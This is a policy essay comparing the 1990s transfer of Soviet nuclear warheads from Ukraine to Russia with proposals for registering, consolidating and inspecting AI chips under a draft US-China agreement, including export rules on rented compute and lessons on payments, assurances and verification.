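In December 1992, Ukraine's foreign ministry told foreign embassies that Ukraine had a right to own "all components of nuclear warheads" on its territory. Russia in Global Affairs points out that this wording avoided the term "nuclear weapons", which would have implied that Ukraine was a nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Budjeryn does not think the claim was an attempt to keep a nuclear deterrent. The claim did give Ukraine grounds to ask for compensation.

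### Why Russia became the custodian

In December 1991 it was not yet settled that Russia would take all the warheads. US Secretary of State James Baker said that month that Soviet weapons should remain under "a single unified authority", but left Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to decide what that authority would be. He allowed for collective decisions on using the weapons. According to Budjeryn, the last Soviet defense minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, was willing to leave weapons in the other republics as long as Moscow controlled them. Two senior American officials, Brent Scowcroft and Dick Cheney, initially welcomed having some of the arsenal outside Russia because it would weaken the old Soviet military.

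Russia also began by trying to keep the strategic forces under a joint command of the former republics. Pifer writes that this quickly proved unworkable, and that Russia then set out to bring every warhead home. Several things made it the obvious choice:

- Other governments recognized Russia as the Soviet Union's legal successor and as a nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of the other republics also considered themselves successors, but none had nuclear status under the treaty.
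- About three-quarters of the arsenal was already in Russia, along with the 12th Main Directorate's headquarters and the plants that could take warheads apart. Storage was short, however, and Budjeryn notes that Russia had too little room for all the uranium from dismantled weapons.
- Washington and Moscow wanted the same result. The United States made it a condition of recognizing the new states that they promise to disarm, and Russia refused to let START I take effect until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

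The transfer also did little to change the nuclear balance between Russia and the United States, because Russia already had most of the Soviet warheads. The countries that lost bargaining power were Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and two of them gave it up fairly easily.

### Ukrainian objections to the custodian

Many Ukrainians did not want to keep nuclear weapons, but they did not want to give them to Russia either. Pifer summarizes their government's concerns as four questions: what would protect Ukraine afterwards, who would pay for the uranium, who would pay to destroy the missiles and silos, and how, where and under what conditions the weapons would be eliminated.

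Russia and Ukraine could not settle these questions alone. Presidents Kravchuk and Yeltsin seemed to settle them at Massandra, in Crimea, in September 1993, but the deal collapsed almost immediately. The United States then joined the talks. Russia accepted this because Washington also wanted the warheads out of Ukraine, while Ukraine hoped that American involvement would get it better terms.

Opposition in Ukraine's parliament had already been growing. In April 1993, 162 politicians signed a statement with 13 further conditions, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet.

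Some of the officers involved are still bitter. Oleksandr Skipalskiy, who headed Ukraine's military intelligence in the 1990s, told RFE/RL that Russia showed Ukrainian observers a building where it claimed to process the warheads but did not let them inside. He also thinks Moscow exaggerated the danger of nuclear terrorism so that Washington would pressure Ukraine. General Filatov complained to The Ukrainian Week that the Soviet General Staff kept operating after the Soviet Union dissolved.

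In 1992 Russia offered to allow observation so that the shipments would restart, but if Skipalskiy is right, that observation was worth very little. Ukraine had no other custodian, and it had already sent the tactical warheads away. Owners of small chip clusters would want to settle inspection rights before moving any chips.

### Who controls a chip

Launching a Soviet missile took a decision by the president and secret codes. Anyone with a credit card can rent an AI chip, though a large cluster usually requires a contract. For a rented chip, control is divided among at least five parties:

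- The owner, who paid for the chip and may be a cloud company, an AI developer or an investor.
- The data-center operator, who has the keys to the building and can cut the power.
- The remote renter, who decides what the chip computes and may be on another continent.
- The manufacturer, which supplies spare parts, software and firmware, the built-in code that starts the chip and runs its basic functions.
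- The state where the building stands, which can inspect or seize it. Another state may control exports of the chip.

Sometimes one company has most of these roles. Google designs its own AI chips, owns them, runs the data centers that house them and trains its models there. Its organization resembles that of the Soviet nuclear forces more than a rented data center's does. Inspectors would have to deal with only one organization at such a company, but it would also have the most to hide.

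At a rented site, the operator can usually stop a job but may not know what it is, while the renter knows but has no physical control. An agreement would therefore have to put duties on both, whereas the agreements of the 1990s were between governments that could give orders to soldiers.

### How far the existing controls reach

Companies and governments already have several ways of tracking or restricting AI chips.

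| Means of control | Who can use it | What it covers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventories | Owners | Chips in their own buildings | Outsiders rarely check them |
| Sales records | Chip designers and server makers | The first buyer | Resale through brokers |
| Export licenses | Mainly the US government | Chips that cross a border | Smuggled chips, chips that stay in the United States, and most Huawei chips |
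| Cloud contracts | Data-center operators | A customer's account | Front companies and customers who resell access |
| Firmware | Manufacturers | Chips that install updates | Chips whose owners keep them offline |

Sales records cover the start of the chain of control and cloud contracts cover the end, but chips can disappear in between, as some have through smuggling. Even complete records would show only where a chip was and who was paying for it, so inspectors would still need to verify what the chip was used for.

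A cloud contract is probably the fastest of these controls, since an operator can close an account in minutes. But it works only if the operator is willing to act against a paying customer.

The closest equivalent to a launch code would be a lock in the chip's firmware. A manufacturer could design a chip to stop working unless it regularly received a new digital permit, and could then refuse permits to anyone who broke the rules. Soviet engineers had built the locks into their missiles before deploying them, but Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches. An update would have to add the lock to chips already in use, and an owner who feared a kill switch could refuse to install it.

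### The American rule on rented chips

In November 2026, the US government tried to use a new rule to extend its control from the sale of chips to their later use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore often rent them in a third country. BIS (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the existing restrictions.

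The rule applies to data centers anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The supplier has to ask the data center's operator who its customers are, and if the operator won't say, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a violation. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also covers customers who train or provide models on behalf of Chinese companies.

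US export controls still apply after the chips arrive. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator may need permission for chips it already has if it starts renting them to a restricted customer. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

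This is a much longer chain of control than export licenses used to provide. It still has several gaps:

- The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, a TechCrunch calculation that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites. That is 47 times the threshold in the draft AI agreement. A customer with 750 H100s could reach the draft's training limit in about 16 days.
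- The rule adds up computing power at one data center or at several linked ones. A customer could apparently stay below the limit at each of several unconnected sites.
- It restricts who may rent the chips, and puts no limit on what an American or Emirati customer may train.
- Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it this authority, and that Congress has not passed it.

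A foreign operator that breaks the rules mainly risks being denied more American chips. Russia had similar leverage over Ukraine, whose warheads would have become useless without Russian servicing. But chips last for years, so an operator could break the rules and keep running its existing chips for a long time before the lack of replacements hurt it.

Some host countries are starting to collect information themselves. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. If other countries did the same, inspectors would have the start of a register.

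### American chips in the Gulf

American-owned chips in a foreign country resemble the warheads in Ukraine more than chips in the United States do. Microsoft, for example, operates AI chips in the United Arab Emirates under US export licenses. Another project there divides control further. In 2025, the Emirati company G42 agreed to build a large data center in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

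As with the warheads in Ukraine, the chips are on the host country's territory, but people elsewhere decide how to use them. The host also depends on foreign companies for repairs and replacements, and the US government has a say in whether more chips arrive. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says that about 40 countries, including the Gulf states, already needed US licenses for advanced chips before the November rule.

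The host country can seize the building or stop the chips from working by cutting off the electricity. Ukraine could not disable a missile under Moscow's command that way. The owner might have encrypted its models and data, but the chips have no equivalent of launch codes. A government with competent engineers could wipe the servers, install its own software and probably be training models within weeks, whereas Ukraine might have needed more than a year to take full control of its missiles.

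The comparison is weaker on how the host countries got the warheads and chips. Ukraine inherited its warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed, while Gulf governments invited the data centers, offered them land and energy, and expect to profit from the chips for years. If the United States asked for the chips back, these governments could ask for compensation and a share of the computing power, much as Ukraine asked for money and reactor fuel.

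Moving such chips to the United States would be the closest equivalent to the warhead transfer. It would reduce the number of countries that could seize a large cluster. But it would increase the American share of the world's computing capacity, already about 72 percent, and China would be very unlikely to see that as arms control.

### Candidates for custodian

The simplest arrangement for chips is to make each state responsible for those on its own territory. Each state already has police, courts and control over its electricity supply, and would not have to send valuable property abroad. Article V of the draft starts from this arrangement and adds foreign inspectors. But the state may be the party most tempted to cheat, and if it wanted to train a forbidden model, it would already control the chips, the guards and the power supply.

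Hyperscalers have the skills and most of the chips, and some owners of small clusters already rent space or computing power from them. But all five hyperscalers are American, so China would be unlikely to trust them with its chips. Smaller American companies might also object to handing equipment to competitors. Ukraine had a similar complaint about Russia, which was the custodian of the warheads while it was in several disputes with Ukraine.

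A joint US-China council could supervise the chips without either country giving up its own chips. Scher and colleagues want their Executive Council to start with only these two members because a small group can change the rules quickly, and they would add other powerful states later. They expect most countries to join once the danger is understood. Access to AI infrastructure would encourage countries to join, and those that refused would face sanctions.

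The joint command that the former Soviet republics set up in 1991 is a discouraging precedent for shared control. Its members were building separate armies and soon stopped wanting a common one. A US-China council would be less ambitious, since it would not command troops, but each member would have a veto. The two countries that matter most could therefore each block action against themselves, unless the rules excluded the accused country from the vote. Scher and colleagues partly address this by letting the United States and China each make their own checks without relying on the council's inspectors.

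An international agency would look more neutral. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a small precedent. Since 2019 it has owned a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that cannot buy reactor fuel elsewhere, while Kazakhstan provides the site and its security. An agency that owned chips would also depend on its host countries, and it would need far more money, since buying the world's stock would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It could more realistically hold a limited number, such as chips that governments bought from small owners.

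The arrangement in the draft is the most plausible of these. Present owners would keep the chips, host governments would enforce the rules, and foreign inspectors would monitor compliance. No party would have the combined custody and control that Russia had after 1996.

### One holder or many

Moving the warheads to Russia reduced the number of countries holding Soviet nuclear weapons from four to one. That was the goal, and the move would have achieved it even if Russia had never destroyed a warhead. But if every country gathers its AI chips within its own borders, the number of countries with chips stays the same.

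Following the 1990s approach exactly would put all the world's AI chips in one country. Neither the United States nor China would send its chips to the other. In 1992, the two strongest parties, Russia and the United States, agreed on Russia as custodian because Russia would hold the warheads and the United States lost nothing by it. No custodian of AI chips would suit both Washington and Beijing in this way.

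The United States and China might still agree that no third country should have large clusters outside their supervision. They would then be in much the same position as Washington and Moscow in 1992, and would face the same objections from the countries that had to give something up. Scher and colleagues estimate that without such global enforcement, a US-China halt would last only a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up.

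Supporters of Article V can reply that the agreement doesn't need a single custodian because each side would inspect the other. The United States and Russia did this under START I, when each kept thousands of warheads and let the other's inspectors count them at bases that stayed under national command. On this view, the warhead transfer is the wrong model for relations between the two main powers.

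That is a reasonable reply, but inspectors can only report a violation, and the country they report still has its chips. The more chips it has, the sooner it could do something dangerous. The table uses the capacity shares and chip speed assumptions given earlier, and an assumed danger threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Country | H100-equivalents | Time if it used all of them | Time if it used a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
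| United States | 14 million | 20 hours | 8 days |
| China | 2 million | 6 days | 2 months |

Linking millions of chips efficiently would be very hard, so the last column is more realistic. Even in that case, other countries would have between a week and two months to respond. Slow connections between groups of chips would give them more time, because the cheater would first have to rewire its data centers.

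Responding to a violation is also a problem. Under START I, a country that cheated still faced the other side's missiles. If China broke an AI agreement, the United States could restart its own training, but a second project would make things worse if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger of superhuman AI. They would instead rely on sanctions and, if necessary, on disrupting the cheater's project. Nobody had to threaten Russia with such measures to make the warhead transfer work.

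### What governments have agreed to so far

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about holding or inspecting each other's chips. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. Each describes an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", although the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI.

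On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could build useful habits, and they resemble the first stage of Scher and colleagues' plan. Neither government has announced anything like the plan's next stage, which is confidential reports on data centers.

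Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Neither report mentions any way of checking whether the two countries keep to the agreement.

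On the same day, Trump told other Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation but has emphasized open-source AI and help for developing countries. Those policies would spread AI more widely and are hard to combine with strict limits on who may train a model.

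Chips remain a source of conflict between the US and China. The US rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Washington is using its control over chips to keep China behind, but under an agreement like the draft, it would have to use the same sort of control to reassure China that neither country was racing ahead.

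Within the United States, the government has preferred promises to legal requirements. On 29 September, Trump signed a White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five hyperscalers, did not sign it.

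Outside auditors could eventually help with inspections by getting companies used to strangers examining their work. But accepting an inspector from a rival government is very different from accepting an auditor the company chose.

The incident channel also has a nuclear precedent, the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, but took almost nine more years to agree on the first limits on their missiles.

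## Which lessons from the 1990s hold for AI chips

The warhead withdrawal went much faster than those missile talks, but each of the methods behind it depended on conditions that AI chips may not meet. The governments involved moved the most portable weapons first, paid for the work, traded weapons for promises, started without a full count, and acted while the politics allowed it.

### Moving the most portable weapons first

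Allison (2012), in *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower's Nuclear Arsenal?*, puts the Soviet stock of tactical warheads at 22,000, some small enough to fit in a duffel bag. Allison, a Harvard political scientist who worked on the problem at the Pentagon in 1993, explains that tactical weapons were the easiest for a terrorist group or hostile government to carry off. Strategic warheads were heavier, and most sat on missiles that needed codes from Moscow. The army dealt with the greatest danger of theft early by bringing the tactical weapons home first, on trucks, trains and aircraft.

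Ukraine let the tactical warheads go before it had secured anything in return, and Pifer thinks the way they left probably made the later talks on strategic warheads harder.

Moving the most portable warheads first made sense because those were also the ones governments most feared losing. With AI chips, smaller clusters are easier to move but less dangerous. Thieves could drive away with 100 H100s, but would need about four months to reach the draft agreement's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The owner of 100,000 H100s, which nobody could move quickly, could reach that limit in three hours.

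Scher and colleagues therefore start with the largest clusters. The table shows the schedule from their appendix on finding chips, along with how long the smallest cluster in each group would take to reach the limit.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Deadline for registering it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
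| More than 100 | Day 100 | 4 months |
| More than 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls just before the smallest cluster in the group could finish a forbidden run, but larger clusters could finish one before the deadline. An owner of 9,000 H100s, for example, would have until day 10 to register them but could reach the limit in about 31 hours.

The appendix sets stricter deadlines for big sites than the staged option in the commentary on Article V, which would allow 40 days for clusters of just over 10,000 chips. It is more lenient on the smallest clusters than Article V itself, which sets a 120-day deadline for every covered cluster. Two years seems more realistic for clusters of 16 to 100 chips because they are so hard to find.

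Starting with the largest sites makes sense because they are the quickest to become dangerous and the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues also expect this order to bring most of the world's chips under monitoring quickly. They base this expectation on the sizes of known AI supercomputers, so it may not hold for chips whose owners avoid publicity.

The weakness of this order is that owners of small chip clusters could use the extra months to hide them. By contrast, most of the strategic warheads that Russia collected last were on missiles in silos, where satellites could watch them. Scher and colleagues propose sending staff to the major data centers on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips, but small sites and distributors' warehouses would have no such staff.

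Banning all movement of AI chips from the first day would help. The draft's rule that states must give 14 days' notice of transfers would come close to such a ban if governments also applied it to uninstalled chips. The lesson holds with changes. Inspectors should go to the big sites first, while governments stop portable chips from being moved.

### Paying for the work

In late 1991, the US Congress passed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to help the Soviet successor states secure and destroy their weapons. The Nunn-Lugar program received about $400 million a year for its first four years. It paid for several kinds of work:

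- Safer transport, including nearly 700 pieces of emergency equipment for Belarus.
- Storage in Russia, including 10,000 containers for nuclear material by the end of 1995, nearly 33,000 by early 1997, and $75 million toward a new storage facility.
- More than $300 million to help Ukraine dispose of missiles, silos and bombers.
- Peaceful jobs for weapons scientists.

American aid came too late to explain the withdrawal of tactical warheads from Ukraine. The last of them left in about May 1992. When President Kravchuk visited Washington that month, President Bush spoke of aid for destroying weapons in Ukraine only as a possibility, according to Pifer. The prospect of aid may still have helped, because Secretary of State Baker had hinted in March that aid depended on the new states keeping their nuclear promises.

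American money mattered more for the strategic weapons. Ukraine's economy was shrinking, and its government wanted to know who would pay to scrap the missiles. The United States paid through the Nunn-Lugar program. The price was modest because Ukraine earned no income from the missiles, so the United States had to cover only the cost of getting rid of them.

Owners of AI chips would also want compensation for lost income. Compensating small owners who had to move their chips need not be expensive. If their clusters held 1 percent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, or 200,000 H100-equivalents, leaving them idle for a month would waste between $86 million and $174 million of their purchase price. One year of Nunn-Lugar funding, worth roughly $850 million in 2025 dollars, would cover that several times over and leave a good deal for transport and rent. If the clusters held 5 percent,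 a month of idleness alone could use up the whole sum.

Scher and colleagues rate payments as very useful for registering clusters of about 100 chips or fewer, somewhat useful at 1,000, and of no particular use at 10,000 or more. That seems right, because the hyperscalers would keep their chips and no program of this size could compensate them for losing the right to train new models. Governments could still pay for the cameras and other equipment that inspectors would need in large data centers.

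American critics of Nunn-Lugar complained that the aid freed Russian money for other programs. Chip owners could likewise spend their compensation on new chips, so governments should start monitoring chip factories before they pay the owners.

The source of outside money is also less clear. The United States could afford to help Ukraine in the 1990s, but it is unlikely to pay Chinese companies to move their chips, and China would not want it to. Each country could pay its own small chip owners, and the two could share the cost of helping poorer countries. The draft agreement already requires members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, to fund its regular budget.

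The funding lesson holds for AI chips, with changes. Grants could work for small owners and poorer countries, but governments would have to approve the money before the agreement took effect, because Article V allows only 120 days for the whole consolidation. Nunn-Lugar was still delivering storage containers more than five years after Congress passed it.

### Trading weapons for promises

Ukraine gave up its strategic warheads in exchange for reactor fuel, help dismantling the missiles, better relations with the West, and promises about its security. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*, written for the 20th anniversary of the Trilateral Statement in January 2014, argues that Ukraine, Russia, and the United States all won, and that Ukraine secured its main demands and avoided becoming an outcast like North Korea. Russian troops began to seize Crimea about six weeks after the anniversary.

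The security promises were in the Budapest Memorandum, which the leaders of Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Britain signed on 5 December 1994. Belarus and Kazakhstan received matching documents. The three nuclear powers promised Ukraine that they would:

- respect its independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
- not threaten it or use force against it, except in self-defense or as the United Nations Charter allows;
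- not use economic pressure to make it give up its sovereign rights;
- not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it joined a nuclear power in attacking them or their allies;
- seek help for it from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons;
- consult one another if questions arose about these commitments.

No country promised to defend Ukraine. American lawyers preferred the word "assurance" because "guarantee" might have implied a duty to send troops. During the talks on the Trilateral Statement, the negotiators recorded that both words would have the weaker meaning. In 2013, Belarus complained that American sanctions violated Belarus's own memorandum, and the US government replied that the document was not legally binding.

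Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. President Vladimir Putin argued that Ukraine's revolution that winter had created a new state, with which Russia had signed no binding documents. In February 2022, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Ukraine had tried three times since 2014 to arrange the promised consultations and had failed each time. Days later, Russia launched a full-scale invasion. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine money and weapons and imposed sanctions on Russia, but ruled out fighting it directly.

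Defenders of the deal reply that Ukraine gave up weapons it could neither launch nor service. Allison recalls warning Ukrainian officials that if he were advising the Russian General Staff and saw Ukraine about to take operational control of the missiles, he would recommend an attack. Konstantin Morozov, Ukraine's defense minister at the time, later told him that the country had no technical means of keeping the weapons safe.

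But Morozov also thought tactical weapons could have deterred Russia's "unfriendly political and economic lunges". The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that only nuclear weapons could reliably protect Ukraine. His critics' case was stronger for the next few years, because an attempt to take over the missiles might have provoked the attack it was supposed to prevent. Their case is weaker for 2014. Ukraine had engineers, uranium mines and a missile factory, and might have built a working deterrent by then, although it would probably have lost Western aid and might not have survived the attempt.

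The argument that Ukraine gave up nothing it could use would not reassure a country asked to give up AI chips, because chips work for whoever has them. Such a country could reasonably conclude from Ukraine's case that a stronger power may keep a promise only as long as it suits that power, and that other signatories may respond to a breach with aid and sanctions but no troops. The country would be wise to ask for benefits it could receive while the chips were leaving, as Ukraine did with its first reactor fuel.

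A promise of remote access to someone else's chips would be a poor substitute for a country's own, because the country would have none to fall back on if the operator closed its account.

Most countries would be less exposed than this under the draft, because their chips would stay on their own territory. Leaving the agreement would be harder, because a country would have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, either send its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could find in earlier treaties. A small country that felt cheated after joining would have to stay in or give up its chips, and it would have no court or army to take its side.

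The United States and China could more easily ignore this rule. For such cases, Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as letting each country install switches that could permanently shut down the other's clusters. These would protect a country better than a memorandum because the country could act without waiting for help. They would also give a rival or a hacker a way to shut down much of that country's economy.

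Trading chips for money or goods in installments could work much as it did for warheads in the 1990s. Trading them for security assurances would work only if the country giving up the chips kept some way to respond to a broken promise.

### Starting without a full count

In December 1991, US Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said on television that if the Soviets had 25,000 nuclear weapons and kept control of 99 percent of them, as many as 250 could still be loose. Allison wrote two decades later that nobody had found a single one of these weapons outside Russia. That record is remarkable, but a weapon could have left Russia without being discovered.

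Governments went ahead with the transfer of warheads without an inventory that outsiders could check, and the published numbers still disagree. Allison says 14,000 tactical warheads returned to Russia from outside its borders. Norris's estimate for Ukraine and Belarus in January 1992, plus the roughly 3,000 warheads that had already left Eastern Europe, comes to only about 6,000. Earlier withdrawals from other Soviet republics may account for the rest, but there is no public list to check this against.

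Outsiders are also unsure how many tactical warheads Russia still has. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports estimates ranging from 1,000 to 6,000. A verified inventory in 1991, updated as Russia dismantled weapons, would presumably have narrowed that range.

The withdrawal could work despite this doubt because the army had its own records and the number of warheads outside Russia could only fall. A gap in the records would matter more for chips because new ones keep arriving. Suppose inspectors open a warehouse a year after the agreement takes effect and find 500 H100s. If governments had registered every covered cluster at the start, the inspectors would know someone had hidden the chips, diverted them from a factory or built a new cluster. Without a register, the owner could say the chips had been there all along and nobody had asked about them.

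A register with a fixed starting date would also let inspectors check for missing chips. They could add up the chips that manufacturers had sold, subtract those destroyed or registered, and look for the rest. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret government projects bought their chips through channels that left some record. They suggest that foreign inspectors could check samples of the sales data rather than all of it. These checks would be less reassuring for chips made in the suspected country, because its government could alter the factory's records.

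The register would therefore have to start with the factories. Under Article VI of the draft, inspectors would track each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and assembly to installation in a declared cluster. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This rule would be severe for China's separate chip industry if Beijing refused to admit inspectors.

Article V sets the same 120-day deadline for submitting the register and finishing the consolidation, so owners could move many of their chips before other countries had a complete list of the chips' original locations. The appendix improves on this by having owners report their clusters to their own governments on the first day. A better rule would have governments exchange those reports, even incomplete ones, before anyone moved a chip.

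Starting without a full count, as the warhead transfers did, is therefore a poor model for chips. Governments could begin with crude ways to check what chips are doing, as long as they kept good records of where the chips are.

### Acting while the politics allowed it

The first agreements came quickly because the Soviet collapse left Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan in need of recognition and aid, and neither Washington nor Moscow wanted new nuclear states. Some Americans had also anticipated the problem. Allison was in Moscow during the failed coup of August 1991. On the flight home he wrote to Colin Powell, the top US military officer, warning that the breakup could create new nuclear states and lead to a loss of control over weapons.

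American diplomats were flexible about the form of an agreement. In January 1992, Pifer writes, they offered two options for START I. The United States could reach an agreement with Russia alone, leaving Moscow to deal with Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, or all five countries could sign. Russia preferred the first option, and its neighbors preferred the second. Washington gave Russia time to try the first, but by early April it was pushing for a five-country agreement, which became the Lisbon Protocol in May.

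In November 1993, Ukraine's parliament approved START I but proposed to give up only 36 percent of the missile launchers and 42 percent of the warheads. Kravchuk rejected this position the next day, and the Trilateral Statement followed two months later. Pifer attributes the agreement partly to the fixed date of a presidential summit, which forced officials in all three governments to work faster. A summit deadline should also speed up negotiations over chips, because American and Chinese leaders hold summits too.

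A shared wish to prevent something is harder to create. The United States and China might both fear terrorists with a powerful AI model, a third country with a large secret cluster, or a system that nobody could control. A serious accident could make these fears urgent. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither government was worried enough to stop.

An accident could also lead to bad policy. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues worry that a backlash against AI could bring poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centers. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, were responding in 2026 to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they argue that the kind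 of pacing they favor will be impossible unless governments prepare for it now.

Their preparations include speeding up work on verification technology, so that governments that distrust each other can make agreements, and keeping international cooperation possible. They also want companies to report more about the risks of using AI to develop better AI. They point to the FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, which would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Such reports could help Washington notice a danger before a disaster made it obvious, but would not by themselves inform Beijing.

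Fist and colleagues also want to extend the American lead over China, partly to give Washington more leverage in negotiations. This aim may make a shared purpose harder to find. Leverage helped the United States with Ukraine, which needed American aid. But China is much stronger than Ukraine was, and it may see little reason to join an agreement prepared by a country that was trying to keep it behind.

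Scher and colleagues offer more specific preparations for a chip agreement:

- Governments could map data centers and smuggling routes, share the locations of large sites, and test inspection methods with satellite data.
- They could train inspectors and prepare buildings to receive chips from small owners.
- Companies could install tamper-proof cameras and devices that limit the connections between chips, so that inspectors would only have to check equipment already in place.
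- States could refrain from building secret data centers, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

The 1990s offer a modest precedent for technical preparation. From 1994, American nuclear scientists worked with Russian and Chinese colleagues on protecting and monitoring nuclear material. They reduced the risk of leaks by sharing procedures and general techniques but not weapon designs. The exchange with Russia lasted until 2005, while the one with China ended in 1999, the year a congressional committee accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets. American and Chinese engineers could collaborate in a similar way on cameras and seals for data centers, but their work could draw similar accusations.

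Advance preparation matters more for chips than it did for warheads. The Soviet army already knew how to move warheads when the political opportunity came, but engineers still have to develop secure monitoring for chips. If they start only when leaders are ready to sign an agreement, the opportunity could pass before they finish.

Delay also has a different effect with chips. Ukraine's warheads were wearing out, which gave it a reason to settle. Each year of delay on chips adds to the number that inspectors would have to find and reduces the computation needed for a dangerous model. The lesson that governments should be ready to act quickly therefore still holds, but with chips they have to do much of the work before there is an agreement to carry out.

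### The lessons compared

| Lesson from the 1990s | Condition it depended on | Do chips meet it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the most portable items first | The portable items were also the most dangerous to lose | No. Large, fixed sites are the most dangerous | Holds with changes: register large sites first and ban movement of the rest |
| Pay for the work | Holders needed money and earned nothing from the items | Partly. Small owners might accept payment, but hyperscalers would lose far more | Holds with changes: use grants for small owners and poorer countries |
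| Exchange items for goods in installments | Each side could see what the other had delivered | Yes, if inspectors watch the transfers | Holds |
| Exchange items for security assurances | The stronger power would keep its word | Doubtful, after 2014 and 2022 | Does not hold |
| Start without a full, verified count | The stock outside Russia could only shrink, and the collector had records | No. Factories add chips, and the records are scattered | Does not hold |
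| Use summit dates as deadlines | Leaders met and wanted a result to announce | Yes, for the United States and China | Holds |
| Act quickly during a political opening | The main powers wanted the same result, and the army was ready | Not yet | Holds with changes: prepare verification in advance |
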